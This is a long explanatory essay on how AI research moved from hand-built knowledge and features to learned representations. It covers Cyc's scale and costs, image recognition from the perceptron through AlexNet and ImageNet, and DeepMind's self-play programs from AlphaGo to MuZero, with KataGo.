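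Cyc's staff tried to write each fact as generally as possible. For 10,000 kinds of animals and plants, it would take about 50 million rules like "no moose is a mouse" to state that each pair is distinct. The staff replaced these with one rule, that two groups in the biological classification don't overlap unless one contains the other. The number of assertions (the facts and rules people have entered) is therefore a poor measure of how much Cyc can infer.

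Reasoning over so many assertions was slow, so people also wrote special-purpose reasoners, 20 by 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow on a new job, its staff asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of steps, and often built a new reasoner with its own representation of the problem. One balances chemical equations. The general theorem prover, meant as a last resort, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected a standard reasoning method to be enough once the knowledge was there. In practice, people kept having to design new representations, the work Lenat and Brown had wanted Eurisko to do.

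### The size of the effort

Three dated statements give the scale of the project. The last column is the number of entries divided by the labour.

| Date | Entries | Person-years | Entries per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, forecast | under 1 million frames | about 200 | under 5,000 |
| 1995 | about 1 million assertions | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| 2023 | about 30 million assertions | about 2,000 | about 15,000 |

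The 1995 figures come from Lenat's *CYC* (1995). For 2023, Lenat and Marcus confirm the 2,000 person-years but say only that there were "tens of millions" of assertions. The figure of 30 million comes from Liu, who also puts the total cost at $200 million, four times the 1987 forecast, based on figures from decades of interviews and talks.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the project's estimate, reported by Liu, that one rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to find and test it. At 2,000 hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, or only 8 minutes for each of 30 million assertions. Software that helped with entry may explain some of the gap, and many of the assertions were probably much simpler than the rules behind the 80-minute estimate.

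Lenat's forecasts for Cyc kept changing. In 1995 he said it could learn by reading once it had a critical mass of a million hand-written axioms, and he had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001, according to Liu, he expected Cyc to have 100 million assertions by 2007 and to have absorbed everything humanity knows by 2011. In 2016 he described Cyc as more or less done. But in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), a Cycorp partner explained that each new application still began with interviews of human experts.

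If learning had taken over from hand entry, each person-year should have yielded many times more assertions, but the average rose by only about half from 1995 to 2023. Liu finds a sharper change after 2015, when the cost per assertion fell from about $5 to $0.70, but suspects this was because customers had already written down their business rules, which made them easier to enter.

### How much one project can show

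Cyc passed a million assertions in the 1990s and eventually reached roughly thirty million, without the take-off Lenat had predicted. This is strong evidence against his forecast. It is much weaker evidence against hand-entered knowledge in general, because Cyc was one project with one leader and mostly closed code, and from the mid-1990s it had to take on contracts to fund itself. Lenat wrote in 1995 that he had started it "knowing we had little chance of success".

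It is also hard to say what Cyc could do, because Cycorp never published results on a public benchmark. Its best evidence for breadth comes from a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic. According to Liu, Lenat said that the project needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95% of the assertions used to answer its queries were already in Cyc. That would save substantial work on a new application, but the figure is the company's own, and nobody compared the project with building the same system without Cyc.

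On the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson defended Lenat against the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that Eurisko was more advanced than Cyc and that Cyc was a waste of Lenat's life. Hanson thought it plausible that a learner needs a lot of knowledge first, and complained that Yudkowsky hadn't said what was wrong with the idea. Language models later provided a better argument against it, because they learned many everyday facts from text without the hand-built seed of knowledge that Lenat thought unavoidable. They still depended on people to write the text.

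### What became of the case for traceable reasoning

By 2023 Lenat had a different argument for Cyc. He and Marcus wrote that language models produce plausible answers but can't reliably show where those answers came from, while Cyc can list every fact and rule it used, with its source. In their example from the Cleveland Clinic, statistics linking patients' mutations to their diseases were full of false leads, so Cyc searched for a chain of causes behind each link, such as a mutation that affects a protein and, ten steps later, weakens bone. Some chains also predicted other symptoms, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

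A traceable argument can still be wrong, but a person can find the faulty step and correct it. Lenat and Marcus admitted that Cyc's knowledge was often too narrow, that Cyc was often too slow, and that it handled English less well than chatbots did. They wanted to combine Cyc with language models, which would propose new facts for Cyc to check. When they had GPT-3, an early language model, translate a question about touching a blue object into CycL, the result looked nearly right, but it represented the date as the thing doing the touching.

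Lenat died a month after the paper came out. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, called Cyc "awesome in its scope, and unwieldy in its implementation", and thought its biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary. Later work has kept Cyc's aim but looked for other tools. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) starts from the 16 abilities that Lenat and Marcus said a trustworthy AI needs, but uses a different logic system. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new general-purpose store of knowledge built by a community.

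AlphaProof already combines a learning system with a proof checker, but such a checker needs only a small set of exact rules. A checker for common sense would need something like Cyc's millions of assertions, and most of those have exceptions.

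## Image recognition from the perceptron (1958) to AlexNet (2012)

Image recognition took nearly the opposite course to Cyc. Researchers tried to make machines learn it in the 1950s, then relied for decades on features designed by people, and switched to learned features within about two years of a 2012 competition. It was the first field where learned features clearly beat hand-designed ones, 54 years after the perceptron.

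### Two early learning machines

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt announced the perceptron, promising a machine that would recognise its surroundings without human training or control (Rosenblatt, 1958). The version he built, the Mark I, could do less. It filled a room and sorted images using a grid of 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

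Wires ran more or less at random from the sensors to a layer of intermediate units, and each intermediate unit had an adjustable weight on its connection to the output. Training changed only these weights, so the machine's features were random rather than designed or learned. In his technical paper, *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt offered the design as a model of how brains store information.

A person must supply the right answer for each training image, and the training rule changes the weights only when the output is wrong. Suppose the output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and weights of 0.2 for feature x1 and 0.6 for feature x2. An image that turns on only x1 should give 1, but the sum is 0.2, so the output is 0. The rule then adds a fixed amount, say 0.2, to the weight of every active feature. After two such mistakes, the weight of x1 is 0.6 and the output is right. If some set of weights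 sorts all the training images correctly, the rule will find one in a finite number of corrections. If no such set exists, as with XOR, it keeps making corrections forever.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program had much better features, because Samuel wrote them. He worked at IBM and studied machine learning in his spare time. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, which Samuel called terms. It then compared the current position's score with the score from looking ahead. If looking ahead gave a higher score, the first score had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the terms that had favoured the position.

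Samuel listed 38 terms, and the program used 16 of them at a time. After each move, it gave the least useful of the 16 a black mark. A term with eight marks went to the back of a queue of 22 reserves, and the term at the front replaced it. Eleven of the 38 combined two simpler terms, such as "A and B are both on", which is the same kind of feature as the x1·x2 that solves XOR. The other 27 terms form 351 pairs, and Samuel's scheme gave four combinations per pair, or 1,404 in all, so he could try only a few.

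Samuel's checkers program played very badly at first, but by his account it was a better-than-average player after 28 games. Samuel had no satisfactory way for it to generate terms itself, and he couldn't define some of the concepts that checkers experts seemed to use. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported that learning had soon reached a plateau set by his list of terms. Samuel named five main defects in the original program and reported progress on four, but none on generating new terms. The improved program still lost all four of its postal games against the world champion in 1965.

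In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel wrote that even players below master level had found ways to lead the program into bad positions. He now thought he should have let experts tell the program how they reasoned, a conclusion that advocates of learned features would not have drawn. Feigenbaum was building expert systems on much the same idea.

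### The limits of one trained layer

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT worked out what perceptrons can't do in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. To compute parity, for example, a perceptron needs at least one intermediate unit connected to every sensor (all 400 in a machine like the Mark I).

Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron can't determine whether a figure is in one piece if each of its intermediate units takes input from only a small region of the picture. They drew a long figure in two pieces. Redrawing either end alone joins the pieces, but redrawing both ends leaves the figure in two pieces again. No unit takes input from both ends, so the effects of the two changes add up, and the perceptron fails for the same reason that a single unit fails on XOR.

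A network with trained hidden layers doesn't have this limit. Minsky and Papert knew that, but nobody had a good procedure for training such layers, and they guessed that extending the perceptron this way would be sterile.

Overall funding for AI fell soon afterwards. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and reported in 1973 that it had not delivered what its researchers had promised. He stressed that methods which worked on toy problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. British funders then cut support for AI at most universities. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA moved money from open-ended AI research to projects with a clear military use. People call such periods AI winters, and another began in the late 1980s when the market for expert systems collapsed. Lighthill's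 main targets were robots and programs that searched for solutions, so his report is poor evidence about learned features.

Some work on learned features continued. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published the neocognitron, a network for recognising handwritten characters. Some of its layers slid small detectors across the image. Units in the layers between them responded if any of several neighbouring detectors was on, so moving a character slightly made little difference. The network learned its detectors without labels. The units that responded most strongly to a pattern strengthened their connections to it, so the network learned common patterns, but not necessarily the ones that distinguish a 3 from an 8. Directing it towards those patterns would require a way to pass classification errors back to the detectors.

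### One step of backpropagation

Backpropagation does this. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) traces the method to 1963 and lists a reinvention in 1976. The method became widely known only after Rumelhart and colleagues published their version in 1986.

For a worked step, take an XOR network with two hidden units and the S-shaped curve s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), whose slope at any point is s × (1 − s). The inputs are x1 = x2 = 1, so the correct output is 0. With some arbitrary starting weights, the network computes:

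h1 = s(1·x1 − 1·x2) = s(0) = 0.5
h2 = s(2·x1 − 2·x2) = s(0) = 0.5
output = s(3·h1 + 1·h2 − 2) = s(0) = 0.5

The squared error is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. The next job is to work out how much each unit contributed to it:

- The slope of the error with respect to the output is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Multiplying by the slope of the curve, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, gives the output unit an error signal of 0.25.
- The unit h1 feeds the output through a weight of 3, so its share is 0.25 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.1875.
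- The unit h2 feeds the output through a weight of 1, so its share is 0.25 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

Each hidden unit gets its share of the error through its connection to the output, and h1 gets three times as much because its connection is three times as strong.

Each weight then decreases by the product of the learning rate, the error signal of the unit it feeds, and the value it multiplies. With a learning rate of 1, the weight from h1 to the output becomes 3 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.875, and the weight from x1 to h1 becomes 1 − 0.1875 × 1 = 0.8125. The constant −2 becomes −2.25. After all the weights are updated this way, the same inputs give an output of about 0.34, and the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.11.

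The example also shows why deep networks were hard to train. Each hidden layer multiplies the signal passing back through it by the slope of the curve, which is at most 0.25. If the weights are around 1, five hidden layers shrink the signal to at most 0.25^5, or about a thousandth of its size, so the early layers hardly learn.

### From handwritten digits to SIFT

In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs combined backpropagation with sliding detectors like Fukushima's to read digits from US zip codes. They trained their network on 7,291 digits, and it misread about 5% of 2,007 new ones. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate weights, because a detector uses the same weights wherever it slides. The network learned its features from the pixels, and they worked on a useful task 23 years before AlexNet.

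Most researchers working with ordinary photographs used hand-built features rather than learned ones. One example was SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999. SIFT divides the area around a point into a 4×4 grid and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in every square, which gives 128 numbers. Lowe designed SIFT so that these numbers barely change when the object is larger, turned or differently lit. Training then adjusted a classifier that used the numbers, much as Samuel's program had adjusted the weights of his terms.

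Interest in deep networks revived in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to train them one layer at a time. Each layer first learned, without labels, to model the output of the layer below. They then used labels to adjust the whole network. It misread 1.25% of the digits in MNIST, a standard test of handwriting recognition, which was slightly better than the 1.4% error rate of a leading rival method.

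### AlexNet and the ImageNet competition

A much harder test, the annual ImageNet competition, began in 2010. ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, which people recruited online had sorted into more than 20,000 categories. The competition used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each image had only one official label, though a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. An entry could therefore make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error is the share of test images for which all five were wrong.

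The results up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Those for 2015 and 2017 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the 2016 figure comes from that year's published results. The fourth column is the fall in error relative to the year before.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall | Method | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
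| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | | SIFT and a texture feature, then a trained classifier | hand-built |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% | statistics of hand-built features, then a trained classifier | hand-built |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 36% | deep convolutional network | learned |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | average of several convolutional networks | learned |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 43% | deeper, wider network working at several scales | learned |
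| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | 47% | much deeper network, with shortcuts between layers | learned |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 16% | combination of several existing network designs | learned |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% | 25% | network that reweights its own features for each image | learned |

Hand-built features stopped winning in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, trained a network with 60 million weights directly on the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The network learned its features during training, while people supplied the photographs, the labels, the objective and the learning procedure. That procedure included sliding detectors and "dropout", which randomly switches off hidden units during training so that the network can't depend too much on any one of them.

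The competition changed its categories in both 2011 and 2012, so the fall in error rate from 25.8% to 16.4% isn't a strict comparison. A better comparison is with the 2012 runner-up, which used hand-built features, was tested on the same images and had an error rate of 26.2%. AlexNet made 37% fewer errors. (The often-quoted 15.3% is for a version of AlexNet that used extra training images.) Hand-built methods also seem to have been levelling off. Xerox's team had error rates of 33.6%, 25.8% and 27.1% in the first three years, although the category changes make this less certain.

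The gains continued after the switch, whereas the bottleneck claim implies only a one-time jump. The error fell by 29%, then 43%, then 47% in the next three years. This may be partly because more people were working on the problem. The competition had 21 teams in its first three years combined, 24 in 2013 and 36 in 2014.

By 2014 the best result was close to human performance, which *Deep Image* (2015) gives as a 5.1% error rate. ResNet beat that in 2015. The human figure is basically one trained annotator's score, so beating it shows that the networks were good at this test, but not that they saw as well as people do.

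The switch took longer in object detection, where a program also has to find and outline each object. The 2013 winner still relied mainly on hand-built colour features and used a convolutional network to rescore its results. It scored 22.6% (higher is better), and the 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, scored 43.9%.

### Why it took so long

One cause was that nobody had a good way to train hidden layers. This explains the period before 1986 well, since Rosenblatt's rule couldn't train the intermediate units and Samuel tried and failed to get his program to invent terms. It explains the later period less well. The shrinking error signal was a problem for deep networks, and layer-by-layer training was one answer. But in 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained deep networks on MNIST with ordinary backpropagation, graphics processors and many artificially distorted digits, and reached an error rate of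 only 0.35%. AlexNet wasn't trained layer by layer either, but it replaced the S-shaped curve with a function whose slope is 1 for any positive input, so better training methods still contributed to its win.

Hooker blames hardware for most of the delay. Ordinary processors are good at long sequences of varied instructions, while a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications that can all happen at once. Researchers had been calling for parallel hardware since the early 1980s, but the machines companies built mostly suited logic programs, and specialised neural chips had too few buyers to survive. In the 2000s, researchers found that graphics processors, made for video games and animation, did this kind of parallel arithmetic very well.

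Hooker's best evidence is a pair of experiments. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors. A rough calculation also supports her. AlexNet took about six days to train on two graphics processors, and Hooker writes that ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. At a thousandth of the speed, AlexNet's training would have taken more than 16 years, even without counting the advantage of graphics processors.

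However, Hooker admits that nobody can easily tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Her references include neural-network work on graphics processors from 2004 to 2006, so hardware doesn't fully explain the six to eight years that then passed before AlexNet.

A shortage of labelled images is probably part of the reason networks like AlexNet didn't succeed earlier. PASCAL VOC, the main detection benchmark before ImageNet's, had 20 categories and 5,717 training images. A network the size of AlexNet would have had about 10,000 weights per image and could have memorised them all. With ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it had 50 weights per image. More data wasn't enough by itself, though, because teams that used hand-built features trained on the same images and their error rates stayed near 26%.

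Adding still more data had a fairly small effect. The organisers enlarged the training set for detection in 2014, and when the 2013 winner retrained its system on the larger set, its score rose 3.7 points, from 22.6% to 26.3%. The winning score rose 21.3 points from 2013 to 2014. The 2014 winner had also trained on the classification images, so better methods don't account for all of the remaining 17.6 points. But these comparisons start from data sets that were already large, so we can't tell from them how a deep network would have done with a few thousand photographs.

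Fashion is the hardest cause to measure. Hooker writes that most AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic, meaning it used rules and logic like Cyc's. She adds that students had to learn LISP or Prolog, which were awkward for neural networks. Some hostility to the perceptron was a reaction to hype. Rosenblatt (1962) complained about headlines such as "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks", though he also blamed the weak mathematics in his early reports.

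But researchers often had good reasons for avoiding neural networks. Plaat recalls that experts on game-playing programs thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate, and that students kept confirming this in their master's theses until graphics processors became fast enough. Opinion also changed quickly once there was a clear result. Most entries in the 2013 competition used deep convolutional networks, and by 2014 all the leading ones did. So fashion probably lengthened the delay, but it looks more like a result of the other causes than an equally important cause.

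Hooker compares the situation to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, since an idea needs several things to succeed and fails if any one is missing. On the evidence above, image recognition mainly lacked a training method before 1986, then computation for about twenty years, and labelled data near the end. Solving the training problem therefore brought much less progress in 1986 than it would have in 2012.

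### Does slow progress predict more slow progress?

The 54 years between the perceptron and AlexNet don't imply that learned representations will be just as slow to deliver general intelligence, unless whatever caused the delay is still in place. When several things are missing at once, results can stay flat while researchers supply them one by one, and then improve quickly when the last one arrives.

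The ImageNet results show how badly an extrapolation can fail. Between 2010 and 2011, the winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points to 25.8%. At that rate, reaching the human figure of 5.1% would have taken nearly nine more years, until about 2020, but it took four. Two data points are a weak basis for a forecast, but experts with much longer experience made a similar mistake about the board game Go. According to Plaat, programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years, and experts thought even grandmaster level was at least ten years away when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in 2016.

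Most of the old obstacles to progress in image recognition are gone. Backpropagation can now train networks with more than a hundred layers, computation is far cheaper, labelled photographs are plentiful, and neural networks are in fashion. Networks can also learn image features without labels, which matters for tasks where labels are scarce.

Some of the old causes may still apply to ideas that differ from today's networks. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects and the arrangement of their parts better than convolutional networks do. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors, which manufacturers have tuned for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a similar warning about text diffusion, a way of generating text that could lose out to transformers because current chips suit transformers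 better. Neither example proves that a better method is being held back, since the neglected method may be worse.

The history of image recognition doesn't support a general forecast of either fast or slow AI progress. Removing the obstacles that slowed image recognition doesn't guarantee fast progress, because general intelligence may need things that image recognition never did. The history is more useful for judging a particular proposal. If nobody yet knows how to train an essential part of it, the proposal is closer to the perceptron in 1969 than to AlexNet in 2012.

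## AlphaGo Zero and MuZero: learning from self-play

AlexNet learned its own features, but it learned them from 1.2 million photographs that people had taken and labelled. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs that needed less and less human input. The first, AlphaGo, learned partly from human games of Go. The last, MuZero, learned several games without any human examples and planned its moves without using the rules.

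In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by filling its liberties, the empty points next to it. Good positions are hard to describe, so hand-written rules for evaluating positions worked much less well in Go than in chess.

AlphaGo used two networks. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it by reinforcement learning. The value network learned to predict the winner from games the policy network had played against itself. People designed some of the input features, such as how many liberties a group has and whether a "ladder" (a chase that can run across the board) works. To look ahead, the program combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play and skips many moves. Plaat recalls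 that skipping moves shocked researchers when the method appeared in 2006, because they had learned to check every move to avoid missing a deep attack.

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, 4–1, in March 2016. DeepMind then tried to train a program without human games. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explained that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

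### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes AlphaGo Zero. Its single network takes as input only the stones on the board now and in the last few positions. It outputs p, a list with a probability for every possible move, and v, a number from −1 to 1 that predicts the result for the player to move. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. Training repeats four steps: search, play, record and train.

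Before each move, the program searches by running 1,600 simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows a line of play, choosing the move with the highest value of

Q + k · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average prediction for the positions that simulations have reached through that move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times simulations have chosen it, and the total visits are the sum of N over all moves from that position. The constant k sets how much the program explores. The second term is large for moves that have a high probability but few visits.

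Suppose k is 1 and there are two possible moves. Move A has Q = 0.1, P = 0.8 and eight visits, while move B has Q = 0.2, P = 0.2 and one visit. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 3/9 ≈ 0.37 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.5, so the next simulation tries B. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages along the path.

The search produces a new list of move probabilities, π, in which each move's probability is proportional to the number of simulations that began with it. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations began with a certain move, its probability is 0.75. For the first 30 moves, the program picks at random according to π, so that the games differ. From then on, it plays the move with the highest probability. After each move, it searches again for the other side, using the same network.

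When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The program records each position along with π and a number z, which is 1 if the player to move in that position won the game and −1 if that player lost.

Finally, gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the result. In the second, πᵀ log p is the sum of each entry of π multiplied by the logarithm of the matching entry of p. Because of the minus sign, this term is smallest when p equals π. In the third, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, θ, and c is a small constant, 0.0001. This term keeps the weights small, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

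Suppose the network predicts v = 0.2 in a position from which the player won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If there are three moves, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and π = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the second term is about 1.14. Training can lower it to about 0.80 by making p equal to π, so the network learns to favour the second move, as the search did.

In this loop, z comes from the rules and π from the search, so no person supplies a target. The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first guesses. Training shifts the guesses towards the search's choices, so the next search starts from better guesses. As a safeguard, a new version of the network replaces the current best in generating self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against it.

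Self-play is a kind of feedback, because a better player generates better training data. But it doesn't support the claim that learning systems improve the next learning systems, because the learning procedure stays as DeepMind's researchers wrote it. In DiscoRL, a later project, a machine searches for the learning rule instead.

### What the human games had been worth

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. That version had trained for several months. A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the hand-made features. It had won all 60 online games it played against top professionals.

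Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design solely to predict human experts' moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting those moves, but within 24 hours of training the self-play program was beating it. Imitating experts had apparently limited how well the network could play.

The 100–0 result is weaker evidence about the value of human data because DeepMind had also improved the network. When the researchers trained different designs on the same games, a newer network with shortcuts between layers added over 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the policy and value networks added roughly another 600. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. The two gains may not simply add together, but human design work probably accounts for a large part of that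 gap.

Search mattered even more than these changes. When AlphaGo Zero's network played its most probable move without looking ahead, its rating was 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten Fan Hui. With search, its rating was 5,185. The learned representation was very good, but it needed search to play at a superhuman level.

AlphaGo Zero also kept some human knowledge about Go. Its designers gave it the rules, arranged its input as a grid, and used Go's symmetry under rotation and reflection to get eight training examples from each position.

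### The same method in chess and shogi

AlphaZero dropped the rotations and reflections because they don't work in chess, where pawns only move forwards. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes using the same method and nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, with a separate network trained for each game.

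After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a chess program that still used hand-written scoring. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. In shogi, it overtook the champion program Elmo in under two hours and later beat it by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, so its network must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine.

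The four hours make AlphaZero's training look more efficient than it was. DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games. The full chess run lasted nine hours, so these chips used 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip. Another 64 newer chips trained the network. AlphaZero played 44 million games in that time, while a person playing ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. Chess suited this method because a program can generate games against itself with little besides computation.

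### MuZero's three learned functions

AlphaZero's search used the rules in three places: to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaced all three with a learned model, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, divide into three functions:

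- The representation function h turns what the program has observed so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state: r¹, s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives move probabilities and a value, like AlphaZero's network: p¹, v¹ = f(s¹).

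To consider a move a¹ and the reply a², AlphaZero would use the rules to produce the board after each move and then evaluate the second board. MuZero computes the hidden states s¹ = g(s⁰, a¹) and s² = g(s¹, a²) (rewards are omitted here) and then evaluates f(s²), without ever producing a board. The hidden state is a representation the program can plan with, and no person decides what its numbers mean.

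To train the model, MuZero takes a position from a recorded game and feeds in the next five actions from that game. At each step it compares its predictions with what the recorded search recommended, how the game turned out, and the reward the program received. The loss adds up these three errors over the steps, plus the same c‖θ‖² as before, and backpropagation adjusts all three functions together. (The reward error drops out in board games, which give no reward until the end.)

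MuZero's world model thus only has to predict what matters for choosing actions, so it can leave out details such as a decorative background in a video game. Other world models, such as Dreamer's, also learn to reconstruct the system's input.

MuZero worked without the rules only in its search, although people often describe it as learning without them. During self-play, a real game engine carried out the moves and determined the winner. MuZero also received the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the hypothetical positions it searched.

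MuZero's learned model worked well in Go. MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero with a smaller network. It had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second a move, but its play kept improving when it searched for up to ten seconds. Searching for that long would probably not have helped if the model had been inaccurate.

Atari games test whether the method works from raw pixels. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, MuZero's median score across 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program. Running more than about 100 simulations per move did not improve its play further, perhaps because its model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

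MuZero scored below the human tester in six of the games. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 and the tester scored 4,753. Players of that game must complete a long series of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that starts by acting at random gets almost nothing to learn from.

### What each program was given

| Program | What people supplied besides the method | Training | Strength |
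|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 version | human games, hand-made features, rules | several months | beat Lee Sedol 4–1; Elo 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | human games to start from, hand-made features, rules | human games, then self-play | beat top professionals 60–0; Elo 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, small | rules, board symmetries | 3 days, 4.9 million games | beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
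| AlphaGo Zero, large | rules, board symmetries | 40 days, 29 million games | beat AlphaGo Master 89–11; Elo 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | rules | 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 34 for Go | unbeaten by Stockfish in 100 games; beat Elmo 90–8 and the small AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
| MuZero | a game engine to play in, legal moves in the actual position | 1 million training steps; 12 hours for each Atari game | matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go |

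The training times aren't directly comparable, because the programs used very different amounts of hardware.

Progress in Go clearly sped up after years of stagnation, but most of the gain came before DeepMind stopped training on human games. The AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui in 2015 was rated 3,144, and by January 2017 a later version, Master, was rated 1,714 points higher. That gain came from deep networks, search and self-play, with human games as a starting point. AlphaGo Zero started from random play instead, which accounts for at most its 327-point lead over Master. It also provided evidence that human games weren't necessary, which mattered more for games where good human examples are scarce.

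### What the networks learned

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go. After three hours of training, it tried greedily to capture stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed a grasp of influence, territory and which groups can survive. It also found several standard corner sequences, and later preferred variations that professionals hadn't known. Beginners learn about ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training. The designers of the original AlphaGo had given that program ladders as a feature.

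Researchers can look for such knowledge inside the network as well as in its games. Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) chose chess concepts that a computer can calculate exactly, such as king safety, many of them from Stockfish's hand-written scoring. They tested whether a weighted sum of the numbers in one of AlphaZero's layers could predict each concept. For many concepts it could, and the predictions improved as training went on, although nobody had told AlphaZero about them. This is good evidence that training can produce features resembling those people write by hand. It doesn't prove that AlphaZero used them to choose moves, because a network can contain information that has no effect on its output.

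McGrath's team could find only the concepts they tested for. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lacked. They searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that separated its chosen lines from worse ones. They kept the patterns that were missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions. All four did better the second time. With only four players, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and practice may explain part of it. But if the result holds up, some of AlphaZero's learned features are new to experts and useful to them, which no hand-written feature could be.

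### KataGo and the value of hand-made features

Adding some knowledge of Go to self-play can produce a strong program with less compute than self-play from the rules alone. David Wu's KataGo (2019) learned by self-play, but Wu gave its network input features for things like liberties and ladders. He also trained it to predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board at the end, as well as who would win.

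Wu removed his improvements one at a time and estimated how much computation each had saved. The Go-specific input features cut the computation needed by a factor of about 1.55 and the ownership and score targets by about 1.65, for a combined factor of about 2.6. Four improvements that didn't depend on such knowledge of Go cut it by another factor of about 3.6. With all his improvements, KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, an earlier program modelled on AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu estimated that KataGo needed about one-fiftieth as much computation as comparable methods.

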